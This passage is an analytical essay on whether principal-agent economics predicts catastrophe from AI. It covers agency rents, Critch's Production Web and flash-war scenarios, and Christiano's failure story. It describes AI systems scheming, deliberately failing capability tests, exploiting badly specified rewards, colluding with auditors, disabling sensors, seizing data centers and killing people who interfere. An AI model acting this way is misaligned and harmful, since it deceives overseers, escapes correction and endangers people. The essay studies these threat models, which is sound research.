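4. So anyone who predicts disaster from smarter agents has to explain why AI is so different.

Hanson distinguishes two kinds of loss. An *agency rent* is what an agent earns above the cost of its work because its principal can't observe everything. An *agency failure* means that the principal gets less of what it wants, whether or not the agent earns anything extra. Hanson finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the work done. If AI lets the hospital do twice as much, the hospital loses about twice as much to imperfect agents but is still better off. As Hanson reads it, Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up catastrophically worse off.

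He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. He writes that it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a more capable adviser, or would suffer if every candidate became more capable, and he suspects the opposite.

Hanson also lists conditions that the research has found to make agency harder, including hidden information and hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not on the list, "all else equal". But several of these conditions could get worse as AI becomes more capable. The work of a very capable system may be harder to observe, and copies of one model may coordinate without trying. Hanson's claim could therefore be true with all else equal and still be a poor guide to what happens when these conditions change along with intelligence.

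He concluded that even unusually severe agency problems would not justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knew the details. This advice has become outdated faster than the rest of his argument, because companies now give AI agents tasks that take days.

### How a rent arises

Suppose the hospital hires an agent to recover unpaid insurance claims. (The figures are invented.) Careful work costs the agent 3 and raises the chance of recovering a claim from 0.5 to 0.8. The board sees only whether the insurer pays. It can offer a bonus B for success, but it can't fine the agent for failure, so pay is never negative. The agent will work carefully if

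0.8B − 3 ≥ 0.5B

which means that B must be at least 10. The agent's expected pay is then 0.8 × 10 = 8. Its work costs 3, so it earns a rent of 5. In general, if careful work costs c and raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the rent is p₀c/(p₁ − p₀).

Dean (2017) derives the same result in *G5212*, lecture slides on game theory, for a task that careful work always completes. The rent depends on the limit on punishment. If the board could pay 5 for a success and collect 5 for a failure, the agent would still work carefully, its expected pay would be 3, and the rent would disappear.

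Competition doesn't necessarily remove the rent either. A rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 6. But it would earn 1.8 by working carefully and 3 by being careless, so the board should expect it to be careless.

Better monitoring lowers the rent. Suppose the board also checks which documents the agent sent to the insurer, and a careless agent now earns the bonus only 20% of the time. The necessary bonus falls to 5 and the rent to 1. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar effect for clients who buy work from AI suppliers. When a client can cheaply check which model the supplier used, the best payment approaches the supplier's cost. But the supplier's rent may rise if inspection makes it worthwhile to pay for an expensive model that the client would otherwise not have risked buying.

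The formula has no term for intelligence, but a smarter agent can raise or lower the rent. It might do careful work more cheaply. If the cost falls from 3 to 1 in the original example, the rent falls from 5 to about 1.7. But it might also be better at making careless work look successful. If careless work earns the bonus 70% of the time and the cost stays at 3, the bonus has to be 30 and the rent is 21. Evidence for this second effect comes from a 2022 finding, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, scoring higher than less capable agents while doing worse by the true measure.

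Even a modest rent can prevent worthwhile work. If each recovered claim is worth 20 to the hospital, careful work adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 in value and costs only 3. But the board would have to pay 8 to get careful work, so it does better to pay no bonus and accept careless work, an agency failure in which the agent earns no rent.

In these examples the agent could be a company that uses the AI as a tool. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a supplier that chooses which language model to use and how long to let it think, while the client sees only the final answer. The supplier switches models once its share of the value passes a threshold. These rents go to the supplier's owners. The AI itself can earn a rent only if it can keep something to use later, such as computing time.

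### Ordinary rents and a shrinking share

Christiano does not think his scenario needs extraordinary rents. Carlier and Davidson (2020) report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that he expects AI systems' interests to differ from people's, which would let the systems earn rents of an ordinary size. "Agency rents are what makes the AI rich", he told them. In his view, the main loss comes later, when AI systems together have more influence over the future than people do. People could be richer than ever by then, but they also care about what fraction of that influence is theirs.

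Research on agency measures what an agent extracts while doing its job and mostly leaves out what the agent does with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who buys a gun with her earnings and later shoots her principal. The shooting is terrible for the principal, but it isn't an agency rent. They also think Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Christiano had written that people would be getting richer "for a while", which suggests they would later get poorer.

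Ordinary rents could add up over time. Suppose that AI systems start with 1% as much wealth as humans, and that their wealth grows by 20% a year, through investment and further rents, while human wealth grows by 5%. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth then rises by a factor of 1.20/1.05 each year, so the two are equal after ln(100)/ln(1.20/1.05), or about 34 years. By then humans are more than five times as rich as at the start. After 52 years they are more than twelve times as rich but hold only about 9% of the total.

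In this example, nobody is worse off in any year, and no single contract has to look like a bad deal. But the result depends on a gap of 15 percentage points lasting for decades, and on the AI systems keeping what they earn. If they can keep nothing, they will never have the 1% in the example. Hanson pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence, and that the owners of AI could do the same.

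Carlier and Davidson were not entirely sure why the fraction should matter if the total keeps growing. It matters little for medicine or food, because a person with twelve times the income can buy more of both, but a lot for land and other things in fixed supply, and for conflicts, where the outcome depends on which side has more.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) connects humans' share of resources to their absolute wealth. In its model, human well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of all resources that humans get and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so they are as well off as before when x = 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, humans need only a quarter of them. So far this supports Hanson, since the human share could fall a long way before humans were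 worse off.

An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them a quarter of the output only if it needs them or fears them. Let θ be the fraction of full output that the AI could produce with every resource but no human help. If it cooperates and leaves people a share x, it keeps 1 − x. When people need a quarter, cooperation can therefore benefit both sides only while θ is below three quarters. Once the AI is fully independent, people must be able to threaten to destroy more than a quarter of its output.

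Failing that, they may have to accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them poorer than they were before AI, because the AI could take land and energy from them if they refused. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable. If new kinds of work keep appearing that only people can do, θ may never get that high.

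### Whether anyone has modeled a weaker principal

Carlier and Davidson also checked whether the research supports Hanson's third step. He is right that the models assume very rational agents, but they usually assume a principal who is at least as rational. The fear about AI is that the agent will understand far more than its principal. After extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists had more often studied principals who are more rational than their agents, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

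They also found the models brittle. Small changes in the assumptions can produce very different contracts and rents, so a result about fund managers or salespeople may not carry over to AI.

Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson illustrate the problem with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that does this quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. A contract can't forbid an action that nobody has thought of, so these models leave out this danger.

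A few economists have dropped the assumption. In one paper's model, an employer doesn't realize that a worker can improve short-term results by harming the firm's future. The worker does so, and the employer ends up worse off. Carlier and Davidson thought such models were not very informative, because their conclusions follow almost directly from what the employer doesn't know. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand models, which are still useful. He added that real employers are unaware of a great deal, so if ignoring this made the standard models miss a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had a strong incentive to fix them.

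Hanson had also claimed that there were models with less rational principals and perfectly rational agents, and that these did not show huge extra rents. Wei Dai asked him to name some. Hanson linked to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". When Dai repeated the question, Hanson sent another search and three papers. Dai reported that in all three the principal was either perfectly rational or just as limited as the agent.

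Hanson has called objections of this sort "generic excuses". He argues that any theory makes assumptions, and that critics can always say the danger lies in some unexplored combination of them. This is a fair answer to the general complaint that economic models are unrealistic, but a poor one to Dai, who was asking about the assumption that Christiano's scenario most clearly rejects, and about models that Hanson himself had cited as evidence.

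The habit persists in newer work. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) gives human-AI cooperation as a reason to study contracts, but in its model the principal knows how the world works and only the agent may be mistaken.

### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson's example with real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed a ten-year-old king after a reign of 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents who are subject to courts and police. When agents can get away with it, they have often betrayed their principals completely. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI.

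One reader objected that a list of deposed children is a biased sample. Armstrong had also noted that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers, and the reader thought it would be useful to compare how often each group was overthrown, though nobody in the exchange had the figures. If advisers overthrew children no more often than adults, that would be some evidence for Hanson, since it would suggest that a large gap in ability doesn't make betrayal more likely.

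Another reader thought Hanson had shown at most that the average AI agent would be safe, and that the danger comes from the worst one. If each of a hundred powerful agents independently has a 1% chance of turning on its principal, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The harm depends on whether the remaining agents can stop it.

Enforcement matters in the claims agent example because a bonus of 10 makes the agent work carefully only if it can't keep the money it recovers. If each claim is worth 20 and nobody can get the money back, the agent gains more by stealing than from any bonus the board would be willing to pay.

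Carlier and Davidson thought that contracts would stay enforceable while AI was about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced them. They also expected people to stop using AI promptly if they could not hold it to its agreements. A commenter found this last claim debatable because it assumes much of what is in dispute. To stop, people would have to notice the problem in time and still be able to manage without AI.

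Another objection to Armstrong is that people rarely sign contracts with software. They delegate to an AI by training it to pursue certain goals, and if its goal really were to serve them, they would not need a court to enforce that. This moves the problem from enforcement to training, where Christiano originally placed it.

### When more capable agents leave principals worse off

Economists do have a model in which something close to rising skill hurts the principal. Biais and Landier (2020), in *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents*, let agents choose how complex their work will be. Complex work can be more productive, but it is also harder to do carefully, so the principal has to leave the agent a larger share to keep it honest. In the simplest version, an agent that does work of complexity b, a number between 0 and 1, takes a fraction b of the return. As an illustration,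 suppose the total return is 300(1 + 3b) thousand dollars:

| Complexity b | Total return | Agent's rent | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 1/3 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| 2/3 | 900 | 600 | 300 |

The principal benefits from complexity at first, but beyond a level of one third, the agent takes more than the entire gain from each further increase. Agents want to go well past that point, and in the model they can, because principals find it costly to search for alternatives and each generation of agents competes only imperfectly with the one before. Biais and Landier also found that, among American firms from 2010 to 2016, pay grew more in industries where complexity had increased more, though they do not claim that one caused the other.

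This counts against Hanson's assumption that rents grow in step with benefits. But complexity stops rising when principals would do just as well without an agent, as in the last row, so delegation never leaves them worse off than managing alone. This protection is weaker when managing alone is harder, as it is for a hospital that let its billing clerks go ten years ago and can't threaten to do its own billing.

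Whether tests can protect the principal depends on which systems are the most biased. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, start from the fact that a capable system can deliberately fail a test that a weak one can't pass. Suppose the hospital tests purchasing services and uses the results to decide what each may buy. If the more capable services are also less biased, the board gives the widest permissions to those that score best. No service then gains by hiding its ability, and the board does as well as if it had already known everything about them.

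If the more capable services are more biased, the board would want to restrict the best performers most. Those services would then do badly on purpose to avoid this, making the results useless. The most the board can do is give every service the same permissions. In Hanson's claim, "all else equal" therefore has to mean that bias stays fixed while capability rises. Contract models can't establish whether the two rise together in real AI systems, because that depends on training.

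Market prices might also limit how much AI agents take. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents pursue partly profit and partly a score that is worthless to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Each agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and chasing the score. When agents everywhere divert more capacity to the score, firms need fewer workers alongside the remaining useful AI, so wages fall. Lower wages make each further hour of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to shift capacity back to it.

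The opposing force is the risk of a disaster that hits all firms together. In the model, this risk rises with the total amount of diversion, and a disaster destroys profits but not scores. Suppose an hour of useful work is worth 4 to an agent and an hour of chasing the score is worth 3, so it does the useful work. If the risk of disaster cuts expected profits by 30%, useful work is worth only 2.8 and the agent switches, which raises the risk for everyone else. The same economy can therefore end up with either a little diversion or a lot.

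Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied only the state with little diversion. AI models' guesses about how trustworthy AI is are weak evidence, but Pinter's model gives Hanson's critics the kind of concrete mechanism he asked for. The model also leaves out superior intelligence. Its agents cause trouble only because owners can't control how they use the capacity.

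### AI agents with AI principals

Many AI agents now get their instructions from other AI systems. The position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, January 2026) applies principal-agent theory to orchestrators and their subagents. A subagent reads documents that the orchestrator never sees, and its explanation for a decision may not match how it reached it. The orchestrator could in principle read everything, but it can hold only a limited amount of text at once. A human supervisor has a simpler problem, which is that checking the work may take longer than doing it.

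Rauba and colleagues then sort *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, into two kinds that economists already know. An agent that misbehaves now and conceals it is a case of hidden action, like a worker who is careless when nobody is looking. An agent that behaves well to gain trust it can use later is a case of hidden type, like the seller of a bad used car. The second kind closely matches Christiano's influence-seekers.

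The comparison suggests remedies such as audits, reputations and contests between agents. These work on an agent that wants something the principal can give or withhold. The paper says it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be. It also treats scheming as the rational choice for an agent whose goals conflict with its principal's, which leaves open how often training produces such a conflict.

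### What AI agents have done for their principals

Experiments can at least show whether AI agents behave like those in economists' models. An abstract shared under Hanson's post reports an early test from 2023, in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's wishes in a simple online shopping task.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, set up a cleaner test of hidden effort. A model could keep a small reward, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. Uncovering the danger earned the team a bonus worth more than it cost, so a selfish model should help only if its share of the bonus is large enough. With a fee of 0.10, for example, it needs 45% of the bonus.

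OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like a textbook agent. It never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both Claude models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in some of their written explanations they acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

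Such models would earn smaller rents than the theory predicts. But when the other agents in the game were also AI models, Fable 5 helped only about half the time when there was no fee and never at the highest fee, and its team failed every time. A client could not safely assume that a model that was generous in one setting would be generous in another.

Loyalty is harder when an agent deals with other people on its principal's behalf, because developers train models to help whoever is talking to them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models and found that some refused requests selectively while others refused far too often. Instructions to be loyal and further training both reduced the harm to principals, but the models leaked less of the principal's information only by refusing more requests unnecessarily.

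*Choose Your Agent* (2026) also supports Hanson's view of the young monarch. In its experiment, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. People seemed to do better when they let the AI bargain for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own, but people who only received its advice often changed or ignored it.

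Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a smarter agent serves its principal better. For a week, Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, with nobody approving the deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them it secretly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

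Opus got its principals better prices than Haiku did. It sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The employees mostly didn't notice the difference between the models. They rated deals by the two as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Hanson's monarch is better off with the more capable adviser but may not be able to tell which adviser that is, so competition among advisers would reward good service less. The agents had no known aims of their own, so the experiment tested skill more than loyalty. Some of what Opus gained for its principals came from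 the people on the other side of the deal. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to a buyer represented by Haiku, compared with $18.63 when Opus represented both sides.

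## Harm from processes that no single agent drives

In Anthropic's market, some of the gains Opus made for the employees it represented came from colleagues with weaker agents. If those colleagues had known, each would have had a reason to ask for the stronger model too. Once everyone had it, nobody would have had an advantage, and nobody could have gone back to Haiku without losing money. No employee or model would have planned this. Critch's argument is about changes that come about in the same way but do people far more harm than the loss of a few dollars.

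### Walkers on the way to a restaurant

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's first example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the group keeps going and that walker hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who is at the front choosing the route for the others to follow, and the walkers can change places several times and still arrive at the same restaurant.

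Critch suspects that, in some dangerous processes involving AI, it is easier to change what the whole group of agents does than what one agent does. Similarly, when a group is walking to a restaurant, persuading everyone to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one person away. Critch therefore treats prevention as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules under which agents interact.

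The comparison is limited because the walkers share a goal and companies in a market might not. A straggler catches up because she wants dinner with her friends, while a company that stops to check its software may hurry to catch up only because its customers are leaving. One conversation might redirect the friends, but companies could all agree they were heading the wrong way and still carry on.

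Some robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) are beneficial. For example, a hospital's pre-surgery checklist works no matter which nurse reads it out. Critch thinks AI developers should learn from organizations with very good safety records, which depend on many such routines.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story, version 1a of the "Production Web", goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a way to combine language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to sell "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
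2. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
3. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they make deals faster. With the help of robotic factories, they become able to operate without anyone outside their network.
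4. One of them develops an engineering assistant that also improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who retire on generous terms.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against them.
6. People eventually agree that the companies are pursuing objectives that conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't get past their defenses. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

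Two further versions change who does what:

| Version | First job to go | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Banks fall behind, and regulators lose track of the companies |
| 1b | Engineering | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate themselves. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax theirs or fall behind |

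In all three scenarios, automation rises, human control falls, and humanity dies out. In scenario 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments see no way to do it without a civil war.

A faster version, 1d, starts with a company that gives away bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Developers use the software to create automated organizations that broker deals and keep a share of the profits. By the end of the first year, these organizations are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise ask for regulation. This is close to Drexler's worry about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people.

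Critch wrote every version of the story and gave each the same ending, so the versions illustrate robustness but are not evidence for it. Whether a real economy would reach the same outcome despite similar changes depends on what counteracts people or firms that deviate.

Critch credits several earlier writers with similar ideas. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had already used the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually departs from human values. For instance, a mine could sell ore to a robot maker that sells its robots to the mine, with no human customer. Critch adds that the steps toward such an economy don't depend much on who takes them.

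### A services economy as the starting point

The story begins with a management assistant sold as a tool. It has a client and a task, and at first it only makes recommendations, so it fits Drexler's definition of a service. It also fits the arrangement he prefers, in which AI systems propose plans and people choose among them. The problem starts in the second step, when the managers stop choosing. This can happen without anyone building a unified agent, and the software doesn't need to have goals of its own.

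Our hospital board could buy the same product. For a year, it might read every staffing and purchasing recommendation before approving it. But if hospitals in the next city let their assistants act without waiting for approval and filled vacancies a week sooner, the board would have a reason to do the same. Its services would still have budgets and deadlines, but Drexler's bounds apply to what each service does and don't determine how many decisions the client hands over. Drexler had conceded that an economy of services would tend as a whole to preserve itself and acquire resources. The Production Web scenario describes that tendency when nobody is left to restrain it.

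### The flash war

Critch's other main story is about two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both set their systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, human officers watch the screens under public orders to retaliate, and a malfunction misleads one of the teams into starting a war that also kills everyone.

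In both versions, each country responds to the threat of destruction with a threat of its own. Critch accepts that one could call the war an accident and that better detectors would make it less likely, but he argues that the malfunction would have been harmless without the standing threats.

Some invented figures illustrate how much each remedy could achieve. If each of two countries' systems has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a war by mistake, the chance of a war within fifty years is about 9.5%. Detectors ten times as reliable would cut this to about 1%, without either country having to trust the other. But the remaining risk would last as long as the threats did, and it would grow if more countries joined in.

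Critch thinks a slow war would be less likely than a flash war to kill everyone, because people would have more chances to propose peace. He doesn't rule out extinction, though, and imagines two sides reluctantly building ever deadlier robots until nobody is left.

### Competition as a control loop

A process that keeps returning to its course usually contains a *control loop*, which responds to deviations by reversing them. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, whether the cause was an open window or a change in the weather.

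In Critch's Production Web, competition is the process that drives automation. A company that keeps slow human approval loses orders to faster rivals and shrinks. Its customers only want quick delivery and its investors only want a normal return, but together they reward whichever companies automate. The result is the same whether managers or engineers are automated first. For Critch, the practical benefit of looking for robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) is that someone who identifies this competitive pressure can predict that automation will spread, or try to weaken the pressure, without knowing which companies will lead.

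One reader objected that all these stories assume a very efficient economy. Large organizations can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel against automation. For example, the city will probably not close our hospital for being 5% slower than its neighbors. The control loop is much stronger in businesses like freight or advertising, where customers can switch overnight. So competition may automate some industries quickly and barely affect others, and the pressure on any one board depends on how easily its customers can leave.

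### A model of automated and supervised firms

A small model with invented figures shows why Critch would rather change the pressure than go after particular companies. Automated firms start with 1% of all output and grow by 15% a year. Firms that keep people in charge have the other 99% and grow by 5%. The two groups are equal after t years, where

(1.15/1.05)^t = 99

which gives t = ln(99)/ln(1.15/1.05), or about 50 years.

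If a government closes half of the automated firms at the start, the rest need one extra doubling relative to the supervised firms, which takes under 8 years. If it instead cuts the automated firms' growth to 10%, perhaps by requiring them to wait for human approval of large decisions, they need about 99 years to reach half.

This version leaves out an important part of Critch's argument, because the supervised firms never change their ways. The last column of the table shows what happens if 2% of them automate each year:

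| What the government does | Years to half of output if no firms switch | If 2% of supervised firms switch each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5 | 16.7 |
| Closes half of the automated firms | 58.1 | 16.9 |
| Closes all of the automated firms | Never | 17.2 |
| Cuts their growth to 10% | 98.8 | 21.6 |

When firms can switch, closing every automated firm in the country gains only about six months, because others soon take their place, which is what Critch means by robustness. Slower growth gains about five years, and probably more in practice, since firms would have less reason to switch. A rule that stopped all switching would gain 34 years.

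The results depend on rates staying constant for decades, and real advantages of this size usually shrink as competitors catch up. The model also measures only how much of the economy is automated, not harm. Suppose some automated firms pay their human owners enough to reduce the firms' annual growth from 15% to 14%. After fifty years, they would still be about 65% as large as firms that started at the same size and paid out nothing. Automated firms that are willing to serve people can therefore remain competitive for a long time.

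### Where an aligned firm would turn against its owners

Christiano pressed this point in the comments under Critch's post. He agreed that an aligned firm would automate fully, trade with the other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but he asked where it would end up using its resources against its shareholders' interests. If the firms can still get electricity and build factories, he asked, why can't machines that work for people put the same effort into getting drinking water? He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong.

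He thought that caring about people costs too little to decide the competition. In his example, everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share has fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%. Either way, the frugal take over very slowly, and the person who spends more is still thousands of times richer than before.

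Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that Christiano was treating systems as either aligned or not. Critch considered it unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if each small error builds on the last and nobody corrects any of them. It does not describe a board that discovers its mistakes once a year and starts again from a much better position.

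Critch gave a more concrete answer in a story about an automated chief executive. At first it meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The board then decides that the meetings slow the company down and tells the software to carry on without them. The software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. In Critch's view, the software has obeyed its board throughout.

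Christiano replied that this software is misaligned. If daily meetings are the only thing that stops it from taking someone's property and refusing to give it back, then it was never trying to do what its owner wanted. A good human manager doesn't empty the company's accounts when the board cancels a weekly meeting.

Both are partly right, because the meetings could serve two purposes. A loyal manager might use them to learn what the board prefers. Without them, the manager will make thousands of trade-offs a little differently than the board would have, and the company will drift. Or the meetings might restrain a disloyal manager, who will do something far worse once they stop. Critch's story makes the drift plausible, but it doesn't explain how drift alone could lead to the deaths of the board members, since a loyal manager would know without a meeting that they want to live.

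### Share prices and shareholders

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler questions whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even today. They mostly try to maximize the value of their shares, which can be bad for the people who own those shares. In one of his examples, a company raises its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives. In others, the company exploits a shareholder who is also a customer, or ruins a rival in which the shareholder also owns shares.

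An AI system that faithfully maximizes the share price would do these things without any fault in its training. A nurse whose pension fund owns the hospital's drug supplier might gain $50 from a price increase and lose her job when the hospital cuts staff to pay for it. Critch can use Drexler's point to explain serious harm in an economy of obedient systems. The point gives less support to the story's ending, in which people run out of oxygen, because most shareholders would sell, sue or vote for new directors well before then.

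### Simple goals and power-hungry partners

Critch also argued that companies can more easily make deals about simple goals, such as production, than about complex ones, such as protecting human values. Automated negotiators could then reach far more bargains that raise output than bargains that protect people. He imagined two cultures that both care about humanity. A group that cares only about efficiency and power develops within one of them. Its companies are faster, so the other culture invests in them or copies them to keep up, and in time companies of this kind dominate both cultures.

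Christiano asked for an example of how this would work, and why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate with each other better than the United States and China do. An American firm that gives its methods away to Chinese competitors does worse than one that sells them, so competition should favor firms that look after their own interests. Critch replied that automated firms negotiate faster and more creatively, so two of them might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is plausible, but aligned firms could make the same deal, and his answer doesn't explain why the firms with no concern for people would gain most from better negotiation.

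Carl Shulman doubted the story because power is concentrated in a few governments. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of over $40 trillion in 2021, and China had over $14 trillion, in a world economy he put at over $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly told them that an unregulated race would kill everyone, including their leaders, a handful of governments could agree to stop it. Shulman thought this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

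Critch was not convinced, and estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by one AI system at no more than about 3%. Both were lower than his estimates three years earlier.

### Christiano's own story

In April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months before. Its setting is similar to Critch's, but Christiano says that every machine in it is misaligned.

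In one scenario, AI systems design factories, drones and other AI systems, and things change too fast for people to follow. People judge the systems by results, such as the money in their accounts. Early failures include a financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report false revenue. In a military exercise, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of the city look good.

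People respond to these problems sensibly by penalizing an AI adviser if anyone later uncovers a fraud, adding more cameras, and auditing the auditors. The machines learn to avoid anything that people would eventually discover and dislike, but other machines build and maintain most of the new cameras. Warnings also become useless, because auditors trained to reassure never find anything wrong and those trained to be suspicious always find a problem they can't explain.

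Finally, the machines disable the sensors and seize the data centers so that every record shows perfect news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. Each machine has achieved its goal of making things look good.

People in this story could shut everything down and work out what the factories are doing, but competition also discourages this, because a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano considered the story somewhat unlikely. He made alignment harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected, and he placed each assumption at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile.

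Rohin Shah compared the two stories in his newsletter and found them very similar. He thought both become plausible because people fail to align their AI systems and also fail to coordinate, and that neither would seem very likely if people did much better at either task. Critch agreed. They differed about where an additional researcher would do more good. Shah favored alignment and Critch favored cooperation, although Shah thought it mattered more which topic the researcher found interesting.

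### Which versions need misaligned AI

The flash war could start without any AI system disobeying its operators. In the version with automatic retaliation, the software does exactly what its government configured it to do, but in response to an attack that isn't happening. In the other version, human officers make the final decision. One commenter described a similar war in which AI advisers honestly recommend hair-trigger threats because they are bad at military strategy, and leaders trust them because they are good at other things. Shulman replied that AI systems capable enough to run a war should also be able to forecast this danger. That makes the scenario less likely, but leaders who are afraid of falling behind might deploy the systems before testing their judgment.

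Most of the Production Web scenario could also happen with obedient AI systems. Boards can choose speed over oversight, each regretting that the others do the same, and regulators can lose track of what companies are doing. Companies that serve their owners faithfully can still use up a shared river, because each owner gets all the profit from pumping but bears only a small part of the shortage. Fishing fleets have destroyed their own fisheries in this way without AI.

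The ending, in which machines keep themselves supplied with electricity while their owners die of thirst, also requires that either the machines have stopped serving their owners or the owners have chosen this. Critch allows for the second possibility, since the power-hungry group in his story has AI that is aligned with it. He also quotes an AI Impacts post that describes a mixed case, with both a selfish owner and a misaligned AI, in which a man knowingly accepts a thriving business for himself while AI systems with strange values get the future.

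Christiano is right that extinction by trade is hard to explain unless many AI systems fail their owners or some owners are willing to let everyone else die. But Critch is right that good alignment would leave serious dangers, particularly between armed states. Drexler's services could all work as intended and still take an economy through the first half of Critch's Production Web scenario. Their behavior after that would depend on whether they had learned what their clients wanted or only what their clients could check.

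### A pause in 2026

In 2026, people at leading AI companies said they were in a race of the kind Critch describes. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of their employees signed in July, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that developers must improve their models more slowly.

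Anthropic then delayed training its own next model, as Amodei announced on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and its main purpose was to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. No incident had prompted it, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). One commenter there pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

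This decision is evidence against the simplest version of Critch's argument, in which cautious developers lose to competitors so quickly that nobody tries caution. The delay is hard to explain by commercial interest alone, since Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But Anthropic also behaved rather like the distracted walker, since it delayed the training by some weeks but did not cancel it. Other developers are free to continue their work during such a pause.

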